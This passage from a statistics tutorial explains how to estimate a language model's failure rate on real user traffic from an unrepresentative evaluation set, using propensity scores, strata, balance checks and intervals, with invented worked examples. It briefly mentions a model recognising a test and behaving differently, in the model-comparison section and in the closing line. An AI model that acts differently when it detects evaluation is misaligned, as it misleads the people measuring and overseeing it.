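The odds of the score are therefore proportional to the evaluation density divided by the traffic density. Their inverse is proportional to the density ratio $f_T(x)/f_E(x)$, which measures how much more common a kind of prompt is in traffic than in the evaluation set. The evaluation set under-represents prompts with low scores.

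Collecting more traffic lowers every score but does not change the order of the prompts, because it multiplies all the odds by the same number. The table uses invented shares and an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Share of evaluation set | Share of traffic | Score with 1,000 traffic prompts | Score with 100,000 traffic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 4% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.038 |
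| Translation | 1% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.005 |

Medical prompts are four times as common in the evaluation set as in traffic, yet their score in the larger pool is only 0.038. So a low score alone doesn't show that the evaluation set covers a kind of prompt badly. Nor should the tester put stratum boundaries at fixed scores such as 0.2 and 0.4, because both kinds of prompt in the larger pool would fall into the bottom stratum. Boundaries that divide the traffic sample into equal fifths split the prompts at the same points however much traffic the tester collects, apart from sampling noise. The heart study instead divided the whole pool into fifths, and boundaries set that way move somewhat when the pool's proportions change.

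Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues found the same structure in medicine, where researchers often add a separately collected sample of patients to a finished trial. Nobody knows what fraction of all patients the sample represents, so researchers cannot recover the probability that a given patient would join the trial. They can still recover the odds up to an unknown constant, which cancels when the goal is to estimate the average outcome among patients outside the trial. In a logistic regression, the constant changes only the intercept. Other common models for the score generally do not keep the same form when the sampling fraction changes, which is one reason to prefer the logistic model.

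All this relies on a simple random sample of traffic. If a company logs every conversation that a safety filter flagged but only a tenth of the rest, the constant is ten times larger for unflagged prompts than for flagged ones. The order of the scores can then change, and the traffic shares $\pi_j$ will be wrong. A tester who knows the sampling rates can correct both problems by counting each unflagged prompt ten times.

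### Generalizing from trials and surveys

Well before anyone wanted to evaluate language models, statisticians extended propensity scores from predicting who receives a treatment to predicting who is in a study sample. They did so because randomized trials rarely use random samples of people or places. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, cites a count in which only 7 of 273 social experiments had chosen their sites at random. Randomization within such a trial makes the comparison fair for those who took part, but the effect may be different for everyone else.

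*The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results* (Stuart, Cole and colleagues, 2010) uses the propensity score to model who takes part in a trial. Its example is a trial of a programme to improve pupils' behaviour in 37 Maryland elementary schools that had volunteered. The paper estimates each school's probability of being in the trial from covariates such as enrolment, poverty and earlier test scores. The average propensity score of the trial schools was 0.73 standard deviations above that of the other schools in the state. Only 3 of 1,000 random draws of 37 schools produced a gap that large.

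Stuart and colleagues then tested whether the covariates could make up for this. Neither the trial's control schools nor the rest of the state had received the programme, so the control schools' results should match the state's if the adjustment works. Before adjustment, the control schools had lower test scores and more suspensions. Once weighted by the inverse of the propensity score, they closely followed the state average on suspensions and on third-grade reading and mathematics.

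Substantial differences remained for fifth-grade test scores. Stuart and colleagues suggest that schools may have volunteered because of discipline problems, which tend to appear in the later elementary years and which the covariates did not record. Covariates that are adequate for one outcome may therefore be inadequate for another, so a tester who has corrected the rate of one kind of failure can't assume that the same strata will work for another kind.

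*Improving Generalizations From Experiments Using Propensity Score Subclassification* (Tipton, 2013) works out the assumptions and statistical properties of the version that uses strata. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights* (Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues, 2018) gives the full estimator. In each stratum, it subtracts the average outcome of the control patients from that of the treated patients, then averages these differences, weighting each by the stratum's share of the target population. With only one arm, there is nothing to subtract, so the estimated failure rate in traffic is the average of the strata's failure rates, weighted by their shares of traffic.

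O'Muircheartaigh and Hedges (2014), in *Generalizing from unrepresentative experiments*, divided schools in Texas into strata. Three experiments had tested software that teaches rates and proportions in a total of 90 middle schools. The target population was the state's 1,713 non-charter public middle schools with seventh-grade classes, and the analysis used 26 covariates. Although the 90 schools were spread fairly widely across Texas, Hedges reports that they did not support a confident estimate for the whole state. They did allow the researchers to work out how well the results would carry over to particular districts.

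Hedges also describes an earlier application to a class-size experiment in 79 Tennessee schools. The adjusted estimate for Tennessee differed from the original by less than 1%, and its standard error was about 15% larger. For Los Angeles, the estimated effect was about half as large and the standard error six times as large, so the experiment provided almost no information about Los Angeles. An evaluation set could likewise support a good estimate for a developer's chat product and a useless one for its coding tool.

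Volunteer web surveys are an even closer parallel, as Stuart and colleagues note. The pollster has answers only from people who chose to respond, and often wants a simple percentage for the whole population. A presentation from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences reviews methods for such samples. Rivers (2006) used a propensity score to match people in a non-random sample to people in a random sample, and analysed the answers of those who matched. Valliant and Dever (2011) estimated each respondent's probability of selection and weighted by its inverse. For a tester, the evaluation set corresponds to the volunteers, and the traffic sample to the random sample.

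### Why a failure rate asks for more than a treatment effect

Most research on trials is about effects, which are easier to generalize than failure rates. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points. A trial on unusually healthy volunteers would estimate this effect correctly for the whole country. But the average blood pressure of the trial's treated patients would be too low as an estimate for the country, because the volunteers had lower blood pressure to begin with.

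To generalize an effect, it is enough that the *difference* between potential outcomes is the same on average inside and outside the trial, given the covariates:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0\mid X,S=1]=\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0\mid X,S=0].$$

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues show that this condition identifies the average effect in the target population but not the average outcome under either treatment. The covariates therefore need to include only characteristics that both change the size of the effect and differ between the two groups, as *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) also explains. A characteristic that raises or lowers both potential outcomes equally can be left out.

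A failure rate is a level, not a difference, so the covariates need to capture everything that both predicts failure and differs between the evaluation set and traffic. This list is much longer than the one needed to estimate a difference, because it includes anything that makes a prompt harder for the model if testers and users write such prompts at different rates.

Stuart and colleagues' check on the control schools compared levels of test scores, which was stricter than their purpose required. The programme's effect on fifth-graders might have carried over to the rest of Maryland even though their test scores did not. That may not hold in their case, because a programme to improve behaviour could easily work differently in schools with discipline problems. A tester who wants a failure rate is estimating a level, so the level itself must carry over from the evaluation set to real use.

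### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A developer may only need to know whether a new model fails more often than the old one. This is a question about a treatment effect, with the two models as the treatments. It is easier to answer than the medical version because the tester can give every prompt to both models, whereas a doctor sees only one outcome per patient. The comparison is therefore fair for the evaluation set, but it may still be wrong for traffic, which has a different mix of prompts.

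Suppose half of the evaluation prompts and a tenth of traffic have a hidden feature that makes failure more likely. The table compares an old model, A, with three possible successors. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Failure rate without the feature | Failure rate with the feature | Rate on evaluation set | Rate in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| B | 6% | 26% | 16% | 8% |
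| C | 5% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| D | 13% | 15% | 14% | 13.2% |

The evaluation set overstates every model's failure rate. Model B's failure rate is four points lower than A's on both kinds of prompt, so the evaluation set gives the right difference. Model C halves A's failure rate on both kinds, so the evaluation set gives the right ratio but the wrong difference, ten points instead of six. Model D does well on prompts with the hidden feature but slightly worse than A on the rest. It looks six points better than A on the evaluation set but is 1.2 points worse in traffic.

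Running both models on the same prompts gives a comparison that holds for real use only if the gap between them is stable across prompts, as a difference or as a ratio. A stable difference is implausible when failures are rare. If model A fails on 1% of ordinary prompts, no successor can lower that rate by four percentage points. A stable ratio is possible, but models often have different strengths. For example, the gap between Qwen3-Next-80B and its smaller relative was not stable on the benchmark where their ranking changed with the mix of questions.

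Subclassification can correct the comparison for the covariates that the tester did record. The score doesn't depend on which model is under test, so the same strata serve for both, and the estimated difference is

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_j \pi_j\,(p_{j}^{A}-p_{j}^{B}).$$

This removes the part of the error that comes from recorded covariates. Hidden features still matter if they affect the two models differently, as the one that separates A from D does.

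Testing both models on the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, recommend computing the difference in grades prompt by prompt, because two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Suppose models A and B fail on 20% and 16% of 1,000 prompts and, in the extreme case, B fails only on prompts that A also fails on. The difference then has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for two separate sets of 1,000 prompts. The extra precision does not correct for a mix of prompts that differs from real use, and it may make a biased difference look more convincing.

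Some differences between testing and real use also cancel when two models are compared. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) shows that when taking part in a trial itself affects patients' health, the treatment effect is still recoverable if, among other things, taking part doesn't interact with the treatment. Similarly, a test that lowers both models' failure rates by two points doesn't change the difference between them, but the difference does change if only the newer model recognizes the test and behaves differently as a result.

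The grader's errors cancel only under a similar condition. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that an automated grader's bias can change when the model's style changes, even if the prompts are identical. For example, a grader that is lenient towards long answers will favour the wordier model. The paper recommends checking the grader against trusted labels separately for each model. If its errors do not average to zero, the paper recommends recalibrating it or declining to state a failure rate.

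A developer who has measured the old model's failure rate in traffic can combine that rate with the comparison between the two models. If the old model, A, fails on 12% of traffic and its successor appears to halve the failure rate in every stratum, a reasonable estimate for the successor is 6%. The developer can also repeat Stuart and colleagues' check by estimating A's rate in traffic from the evaluation set alone. If the strata give 20% when the measured rate is 12%, they don't account for some important difference between the evaluation set and traffic, and the estimate they give for the successor deserves little trust.

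## The estimate step by step, with a worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a general-purpose chat assistant gives an answer with a serious factual error. The evaluation set has 1,000 prompts. Doctors, lawyers and engineers wrote most of them, trying to catch the model out, and supplied a reference answer for each. The auditor also has a simple random sample of 5,000 prompts from last month's traffic, but nobody has written reference answers for those. So the auditor can grade the model on the evaluation set and not on traffic. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

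### Choosing the covariates

The auditor starts by listing features of a prompt that might affect whether the answer is right. Obvious ones are its language, topic and length, the number of earlier turns in the conversation, and whether the model has access to tools such as web search. The auditor can also use an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It may capture things that no label covers, such as how technical a question is.

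Statisticians disagree about which features belong in the score. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* describes two schools. Rubin's school uses only features that predict treatment, which here means membership in the evaluation set, so analysts can choose them without looking at outcomes. A newer school uses features that predict the outcome, whether or not they also predict treatment. Adding a feature that predicts only the outcome typically makes the estimate less variable, while adding one that predicts only treatment generally makes it more variable.

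*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* follows the newer school in recommending that analysts include only variables that affect the outcome, and choose them from knowledge of the subject instead of from correlations in the data. The auditor can do this without looking at the new model's grades, because earlier models' mistakes suggest which features matter.

Embeddings make it easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose the experts typed their prompts into a web form that strips out line breaks. If the embeddings capture this difference, a classifier could use it to tell the two collections apart almost perfectly. Every evaluation prompt would then have a score near 1 and every traffic prompt a score near 0, leaving almost no prompts with similar scores to compare, even though the missing line breaks probably don't affect whether the model answers correctly. A safer option is to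 sort the embeddings into a few dozen clusters and use each prompt's cluster as a finer topic label.

Often the auditor won't know whether a feature affects failure. Including it makes the estimate somewhat less precise, but leaving it out risks a bias that confidence intervals won't reflect. If there are only a few such features, it usually makes sense to include them.

The auditor also has to measure each covariate the same way in both collections. If the experts labelled their own prompts by topic and a classifier labelled the traffic, "medical" could mean two different things.

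### Why the model's answer can't supply a covariate

Traffic logs usually record more than prompts. They may include the length of each answer, whether the model refused, and how many tools it called. These features often predict failure well, but the auditor shouldn't use them. Imbens (2015), in *Matching Methods in Practice*, restricts covariates to variables known not to be affected by the treatment. Likewise, a covariate here can't depend on the answer under test.

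Suppose the logged answers come from an older model. The new model makes an error in 20% of its long answers and 5% of its short ones, and it gives long answers to half of all prompts, so its failure rate is 12.5%. Suppose also that the evaluation prompts and the traffic have the same mix, so no correction is needed. The older model gave long answers only 10% of the time. An auditor who stratifies on answer length would compute 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. The new model might fail at that rate if it gave long answers as rarely as the older one, but its actual rate is 12.5%.

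Stratifying on answer length can mislead even if the same model wrote both sets of answers. Suppose that hard questions and formally phrased questions both get long answers, but only hardness causes errors, and that experts write more formally than users. If a user's informal question gets a long answer, the question was probably hard, whereas an expert's question may get one just because of its formal phrasing. Among long answers, the model therefore fails more often on the users' questions, a difference that stratifying on length creates even if the two collections are equally hard overall.

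When grading single responses, the auditor can still use the number of earlier turns as a covariate. The auditor can also use whether tools were available, but not whether the model chose to call them.

### Which differences between prompts matter

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides some evidence about which features to record. Seegmiller and Preum divided the English prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, by date, by place, by how early the user had started using the service, and by how many prompts the user sent per day.

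This gave 192 settings in which a model trained on one group's prompts answers another group's prompts. For each setting, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small open models on the first group's conversations and tested them on the second group's prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer was better than that of the same base model fine-tuned on the second group's conversations. They also measured the similarity of the two groups' prompts with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that compares embeddings. Random splits of the same prompts scored 0.96.

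| How the groups differ | Similarity of prompts | Model trained on the other group loses | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Kind of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts from different kinds of user looked more alike than prompts from different dates, yet the models lost about twice as often when the kind of user changed as when the date changed. They lost almost as often as when the place changed, even though prompts from different places looked completely different. So a high overall similarity score is weak evidence that an evaluation set is close enough to traffic, because the two may be similar in most ways and differ in one that matters a lot.

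The auditor can learn little from the loss rates. The study changed what the models were trained on, while the auditor tests one finished model on different prompts, and a large model trained on a wide range of text probably varies much less between groups. The comparison by date was also milder, because the opponent learned from every month up to the test month, including the months the other model had learned from. The training groups for users and places were separate. This difference may account for some of the gap between 44% and 87%.

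Still, the study suggests recording who sends a prompt and from where. An evaluation prompt has no real user or location, so the auditor has to rely on traces of such information in the text. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found some possible traces. Heavy users often sent filled-in templates, later prompts were longer and gave more detailed formatting instructions, and prompts from different places varied in their cultural references and their English. Any difference these traces don't capture remains hidden.

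One of the study's example prompts from Paris is in French, even though the study kept only conversations that WildChat had classified as English. Automatic labels are sometimes wrong like this, so it's worth checking them by reading a sample of the prompts.

### Fitting the score

The auditor now pools all 6,000 prompts and fits a logistic regression that predicts membership in the evaluation set. The difficult part is deciding which squares and interactions to include. Eighteen covariates already give 189 possible terms. The 1,000 raw numbers of a typical embedding would give 501,500, which is another reason to reduce the embedding to clusters first.

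Imbens describes a stepwise procedure from the textbook he wrote with Rubin. The researcher picks a few covariates that the propensity-score model must contain, usually because they are likely to affect the outcome. The procedure then adds the remaining covariates one by one, as long as each improves the fit enough, meaning that its likelihood ratio statistic exceeds 1. It then does the same for squares and interactions, with a stricter threshold of 2.71. In a study of lottery winners with 18 covariates, Imbens chose four in advance, and the procedure added four more covariates and ten squares and interactions.

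Imbens admits that no formal result shows these thresholds are the best. He cares more about whether the final estimate depends on them. If another reasonable way of fitting the score gives a clearly different estimate, he would doubt both estimates.

### Cutting the strata

The auditor sorts the 5,000 traffic prompts by score and cuts them into five strata of 1,000. Each evaluation prompt goes into the stratum whose score range contains its score. From the lowest scores to the highest, the strata receive 20, 60, 120, 250 and 550 evaluation prompts. The lowest stratum consists mainly of everyday requests that the experts rarely wrote, such as rewriting an email, and the highest consists mainly of long technical questions.

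Cutting at quantiles of traffic gives each of the five strata a weight of one fifth. If the auditor had divided the evaluation prompts into equal fifths instead, the lowest stratum would hold 200 evaluation prompts and 60% of traffic, and the estimate would apply a single failure rate to most of what users send.

The custom of using five strata goes back to Cochran. *An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (2018) follows it, but recommends fewer strata if one of the five would contain nobody from the study sample. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) gives the example of an experiment in Indiana schools whose sample allowed only three strata of equal size.

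There are also reasons to use more than five strata. *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (2016) compares the strata to the bars of a histogram that approximates a smooth curve. If the number of strata stays fixed, some error remains however much data the researcher collects. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* reports advice that large data sets may need more than five strata and that researchers should repeat the analysis with different numbers of strata to see whether the result changes. *Bayesian-based Propensity Score Subclassification Estimator* (2024) treats the number of strata as unknown and estimates it from the data.

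Imbens and Rubin's rule also lets the data decide. Their textbook chapter, *Subclassification on the Propensity Score* (2015), calls the strata blocks, and Imbens's article spells out the steps:

1. Put every unit in a single stratum.
2. In each stratum, compare the average log-odds of the score for treated and untreated units, using a t-statistic.
3. If the t-statistic is 1.96 or less, leave the stratum alone.
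4. Otherwise, split the stratum at its median score, unless one of the halves would have fewer than four treated units, fewer than four untreated units, or fewer than K + 3 units in total, where K is the number of covariates.
5. Repeat until no stratum needs splitting or can be split.

If the researcher only wants the average effect for treated patients, the rule is to split at the median score of those patients. The auditor only wants the failure rate in traffic, so the natural choice is to split at the median score of the traffic prompts.

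The rule makes strata finer where there are plenty of data, and the auditor's top stratum, with 550 evaluation prompts, could probably be split into several. But a minimum of four prompts is too low for estimating failure rates. A model that fails half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 59 prompts with no failures. The lowest stratum has only 20, and splitting it would leave even fewer in each part.

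### Checking balance

Before grading anything, the auditor checks whether the strata have made the two collections comparable. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, uses such checks to judge whether the model for the score is adequate. A convenient measure, which Imbens recommends for judging how far apart the groups are, is the normalized difference. For one covariate, with averages $\bar X_E$ and $\bar X_T$ in the evaluation set and traffic and variances $s_E^2$ and $s_T^2$, it is

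$$d=\frac{\bar X_E-\bar X_T}{\sqrt{(s_E^2+s_T^2)/2}} .$$

Suppose 30% of traffic is not in English, compared with 16% of the evaluation set. The normalized difference is −0.34. To check how much the strata reduce this difference, the auditor calculates the share of non-English evaluation prompts in each stratum and averages the five shares, as she will later do with the failure rates. On the first attempt the average is 22%, and the difference from traffic is still −0.19 on the same scale. By a common rule of thumb, a difference beyond 0.1 in either direction is a concern.

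The auditor finds that nearly all the non-English prompts in the evaluation set came from doctors. Language therefore predicts membership differently for medical prompts than for others, and the logistic regression had no term for this. The auditor adds an interaction between language and topic, refits the score and cuts new strata. The average is now 29% and the normalized difference is −0.02. The counts of 20, 60, 120, 250 and 550 come from this second attempt.

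*A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* covered 894 medical articles and found that about a fifth reported no check for balance. Among the rest, significance tests were the most common method, even though statisticians widely discourage using them for this purpose.

The trouble is that a significance test depends on the sample size as well as on the imbalance. A normalized difference of 0.05 is trivial. With 1,000 evaluation prompts and 5,000 from traffic, it gives a t-statistic of about 1.4, which passes the usual test. With 10,000 and a million, it gives about 5, which fails badly. The opposite happens in the lowest stratum. With only 20 evaluation prompts there, even a large normalized difference of 0.4 gives a t-statistic of 1.8 and passes. (The F statistics from the heart study also depend on the sample size.)

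As in the heart study, the auditor should check each stratum as well as the overall average. Some imbalance will remain, as *Simultaneous Record Linkage and Causal Inference with Propensity Score Subclassification* (2017) notes it often does. In the lowest stratum, the auditor can't measure it well.

### Grading and combining

The auditor runs the model on the evaluation prompts and grades the answers only after the strata are final. If someone has already graded the answers, the auditor can keep the grades in a separate file until then, which preserves the separation between design and outcomes that Rubin recommends.

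| Stratum | Share of traffic | Evaluation prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 20% | 20 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Second | 20% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.3 points |
| Third | 20% | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 0.7 points |
| Fourth | 20% | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 1.6 points |
| Highest scores | 20% | 550 | 110 | 20.0% | 4.0 points |
| **All** | **100%** | **1,000** | **135** | **13.5% (raw)** | **6.6%** |

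The raw failure rate is 13.5%, about twice the stratified estimate of 6.6% for traffic. The raw rate is higher because 55% of the evaluation prompts are like those in the top fifth of traffic, where the model fails most often.

To see how much the choice of strata matters, the auditor can merge the lowest three. The merged stratum holds 60% of traffic and 200 evaluation prompts with five failures, a rate of 2.5%. The estimate becomes 0.6 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.1%. It rises because 120 of the 200 prompts come from the third stratum, the riskiest of the three, while traffic is spread evenly across them. The merged rate varies less from sample to sample but is somewhat biased. The half-point change is small here, but it would matter if the auditor had to decide whether the model meets a limit of 7%.

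### What the standard error hides

The usual formula treats the strata as separate random samples. With traffic shares $\pi_j$, failure rates $p_j$ and numbers of evaluation prompts $n_j$, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\theta_T)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\pi_j^2\,\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j} .$$

In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 5.3% to 7.9%.

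The formula leaves out several sources of error. The auditor has only a sample of traffic, so the boundaries of the strata are slightly off. With 5,000 traffic prompts, this contributes only about 0.1 points, and the total standard error stays below 0.7. The auditor also estimated the scores, and *Simultaneous Record Linkage* points out that the usual formula does not account for this.

Imbalance inside the strata can do more damage. Buchanan and colleagues simulated trials with about 1,000 participants and a sample of 4,000 people from the target population, using the correct form of model for the score. The 95% intervals from stratification contained the true effect 96–98% of the time when the only covariate had two values, but only 70–91% of the time when it was continuous, depending on how strongly it affected participation and the size of the treatment effect. The estimates were biased,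 and the formula accounts only for random variation.

The same could happen to the auditor. Suppose the experts' prompts in the top stratum tend to be harder than the real traffic there, and the true failure rate for that traffic is 17% instead of 20%. The estimate would then be 0.6 points too high, almost one standard error.

The formula is most wrong for the lowest stratum, which has the fewest prompts. Because $p_1$ is zero, the term $p_1(1-p_1)/n_1$ is also zero, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to that stratum's failure rate. The other four strata each contribute about a quarter of the variance.

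But 20 correct answers are weak evidence. If the model failed on 5% of these prompts, it would still get 20 out of 20 right 36% of the time. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p that solves

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,$$

which is 13.9%. A fifth of traffic belongs to this stratum, so a rate that high would add 0.2 × 13.9 = 2.8 points to the estimate and bring it to 9.4%, well above the top of the interval.

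The estimate is very sensitive to failures in the lowest stratum. If one of the 20 answers there had been wrong, the estimate would rise by one point to 7.6%, and the standard error would rise from 0.67 to 1.18 points. One more failure in the top stratum would raise the estimate by only 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues, who reweight language-model scores to match a deployment, find the same sensitivity in their variance calculations, which contain the square of the density ratio. Prompts in the lowest stratum are ten times as common in traffic as in the evaluation set, so their squared ratio is 100.

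Bootstrapping, which resamples the data and repeats the whole analysis, is a good way to account for uncertainty in the estimated propensity scores. It captures little of the uncertainty about the lowest stratum's failure rate, because all 20 answers there are correct and there are no failures to resample.

A better interval starts from one that still works when there are no failures, such as Wilson's interval for a proportion. The auditor computes it for each stratum and notes the distance $u_j-p_j$ from the observed rate to the upper end. The upper limit for traffic is then

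$$\hat\theta_T+\sqrt{\sum_j \pi_j^2\,(u_j-p_j)^2},$$

and the lower limit uses the distances to the lower ends in the same way. This gives an interval from 5.6% to 10.4%. It stretches much further up than down, as it should when the largest uncertainty is about a stratum whose observed rate is already zero.

To narrow this interval, the auditor needs more prompts like those in the lowest stratum. If experts wrote 180 more and the model answered them all correctly, the highest plausible failure rate in that stratum would fall from 13.9% to 1.5%, and the most it could add to the estimate would fall from 2.8 points to 0.3. Adding 180 prompts to the top stratum instead would reduce the usual standard error from 0.67 to about 0.65 points and leave the lowest stratum with only 20 prompts.

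## Traffic that the evaluation set does not cover

The lowest stratum in the worked example held a fifth of traffic but only 20 evaluation prompts. If it had held no prompts, the estimate would be missing one of the stratum failure rates in its weighted average. Hedges says that an experiment with an empty stratum has, in effect, infinite variance, because it supports no estimate for the population the researchers care about. He adds that researchers typically report the conventional estimate anyway, as if it applied to everyone.

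The auditor could easily make the same mistake by averaging the four strata that still have prompts and treating the result, 8.3%, as the failure rate for all traffic. It is the rate for only four fifths of traffic, and the evaluation set contains no information about the rest.

### Gaps from chance and gaps by construction

Some gaps occur by chance. About 2% of the experts' prompts fell in the lowest stratum, so if the experts had written only 100 prompts in the same way, the stratum would have had a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of being empty. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to 0.2%. *Redefining Populations of Inference for Generalizations from Small Studies* (Chan, Oh and Wilson, 2022) explains that small samples are prone to such gaps, using the example of a trial in 54 Indiana schools whose results researchers wanted to apply to 1,460.

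Other gaps come from the design of the evaluation set, and more prompts of the same kind won't fill them. Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport*, give the example of a drug trial that admits only people with a body mass index above 35. The trial has no data on anyone below 35, however many patients enrol. Likewise, an evaluation set that contains only opening messages has no data on the tenth message of a conversation.

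An evaluation set built from real traffic can still leave some of it uncovered. WildBench, a benchmark derived from more than a million real chatbot logs, includes conversation histories of up to five turns but grades only single responses, as *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out. Single-response grades are enough to estimate the share of responses that fail, but not the share of conversations that go wrong.

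### Looking for gaps in the scores

A tester can look for gaps, which are score ranges with plenty of traffic prompts but no evaluation prompts, by plotting the scores of both sets on the same axis. The log-odds are easier to read than the scores themselves, which bunch up near zero when the traffic sample is large.

For a numerical check, *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) suggests counting how much of the target population has scores outside the 5th to 95th percentiles of the study sample. In the worked example, the 5th percentile of the evaluation prompts falls about halfway through the second stratum, so roughly 30% of traffic lies below it. No stratum is empty, but for nearly a third of traffic the auditor is relying on the 50 evaluation prompts with the lowest scores. (Traffic above the 95th percentile is no concern here, because evaluation prompts are plentiful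 at that end.)

The plot can miss a gap in coverage if the model for the score is wrong. For example, an evaluation set may have legal prompts and Hindi prompts but no Hindi legal prompts. A logistic regression without an interaction between language and topic may then give Hindi legal traffic an intermediate score. That traffic would fall in a stratum with many evaluation prompts, none of them comparable. Chan and colleagues note that comparing the covariates directly avoids dependence on the score model. The tester can therefore also cross-tabulate each pair of important covariates and look for cells that have traffic but no evaluation prompts.

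### Tipton's generalizability index

In 2014 Elizabeth Tipton proposed a single number for how closely a study sample resembles a population. Divide the scores into k bins, and let $w_{pj}$ and $w_{sj}$ be the shares of the population and the sample in bin j. The generalizability index is

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sqrt{w_{pj}\,w_{sj}} .$$

The index equals 1 if the shares match in every bin and 0 if the sample and the population have no bin in common. In *The Generalizer*, Tipton (2021) interprets a value above 0.90 to mean that the sample resembles the population at least as closely as a random sample of the same size would. She advises against generalizing at all if the value is below 0.50. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the researcher has to reweight the sample. Ling and colleagues split this range at 0.8 and describe values from 0.8 to 0.9 as high, with very little bias after reweighting.

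The index can be high even when there is a serious gap. Tipton gives an example with three samples of 40 schools and a population in which 20% of schools are urban, 30% rural, 40% suburban and 10% in towns. The labels A to C are added here, and the index is calculated by treating each type of school as a bin.

| Sample | Urban | Rural | Suburban | Town | Index | Increase in standard error from reweighting |
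|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 14 | 13 | 6 | 0.99 | 2% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.83 | Reweighting impossible |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.88 | 64% |

Sample B contains no rural schools, so nobody can reweight it to represent the population, yet its index of 0.83 counts as high. To see why, let θ be the share of the population in bins that the sample also reaches, and τ the share of the sample in bins that the population also reaches. Tipton shows that the index can be rewritten as

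$$B=\sqrt{\theta\tau}\,\sum_{j}\sqrt{w'_{pj}\,w'_{sj}},$$

where the sum covers only the shared bins and the new weights are shares within them. Neither τ nor the sum can exceed 1, so the index is at most $\sqrt{\theta}$. That is a weak limit. A sample that misses 19% of the population can still score 0.90.

According to *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026), the same formula, known elsewhere as the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is hard to interpret because its values mostly fall between 0.8 and 1 in practice. The paper favors the overlap coefficient, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. The overlap coefficient is 0.90 for sample A, 0.70 for B and 0.55 for C. These values are more spread out, but C now looks worse than B, even though C is the one a researcher can reweight.

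The auditor's evaluation set has an index of 0.88. A random sample of 1,000 traffic prompts, sorted into the same five strata, would have an index of about 0.9995. Tipton's 0.90 threshold was meant for experiments with a few dozen schools, and it is too lenient for an evaluation set of this size. If the 20 prompts in the lowest stratum had been in the highest one instead, the lowest stratum would be empty, but the index would still be 0.83. A tester who reports the index should therefore also report θ, the share of traffic that has any counterpart in the evaluation set.

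### Large experiments with narrow coverage

Hedges uses the Tennessee and Texas experiments described earlier to argue that even a very large study may not cover everything. Tennessee invited every school district in the state to join its class-size experiment, but schools had to accept random assignment of teachers and pupils and keep each pupil in the assigned class size for four years. Data from the schools that accepted could support an estimate for Tennessee but not for Los Angeles. Hedges concludes that we should be sceptical of claims that any single study is general enough to guide policy.

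Part of this comes from how researchers recruit. For *The Convenience of Large Urban School Districts* (2019), Tipton, Spybrook and colleagues interviewed the researchers who ran 37 education trials and obtained data on the schools in 34 of them. Many of these researchers had recruited schools through existing contacts or near their own institutions. The trials over-represented large schools in large urban districts and under-represented schools in small rural ones. Recruiting more schools through the same contacts would make estimates more precise but probably wouldn't improve coverage. An evaluation set written by one team of experts has the same weakness.

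### More covariates, less overlap

A tester who worries about hidden differences will want to record more covariates, but each extra covariate makes it easier to tell evaluation prompts from traffic. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show how severe this trade-off becomes in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*.

Small differences across many covariates add up. Suppose the covariates are independent and normally distributed, each has a mean that differs by 0.2 standard deviations between the evaluation set and traffic, and the pool contains equal numbers of evaluation and traffic prompts. With p covariates, the best possible classifier identifies a prompt's origin with accuracy $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{p})$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

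| Number of covariates | Accuracy of the best classifier | Share of traffic with a score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0% |
| 25 | 69% | 4% |
| 100 | 84% | 46% |
| 400 | 98% | 93% |

With 400 covariates, 93% of traffic consists of prompts at least nine times as common in traffic as in the evaluation set. With more still, the scores separate almost completely, until no stratum contains both kinds of prompt. (A model might use the same differences to recognize that it is being tested, which a later section discusses.)

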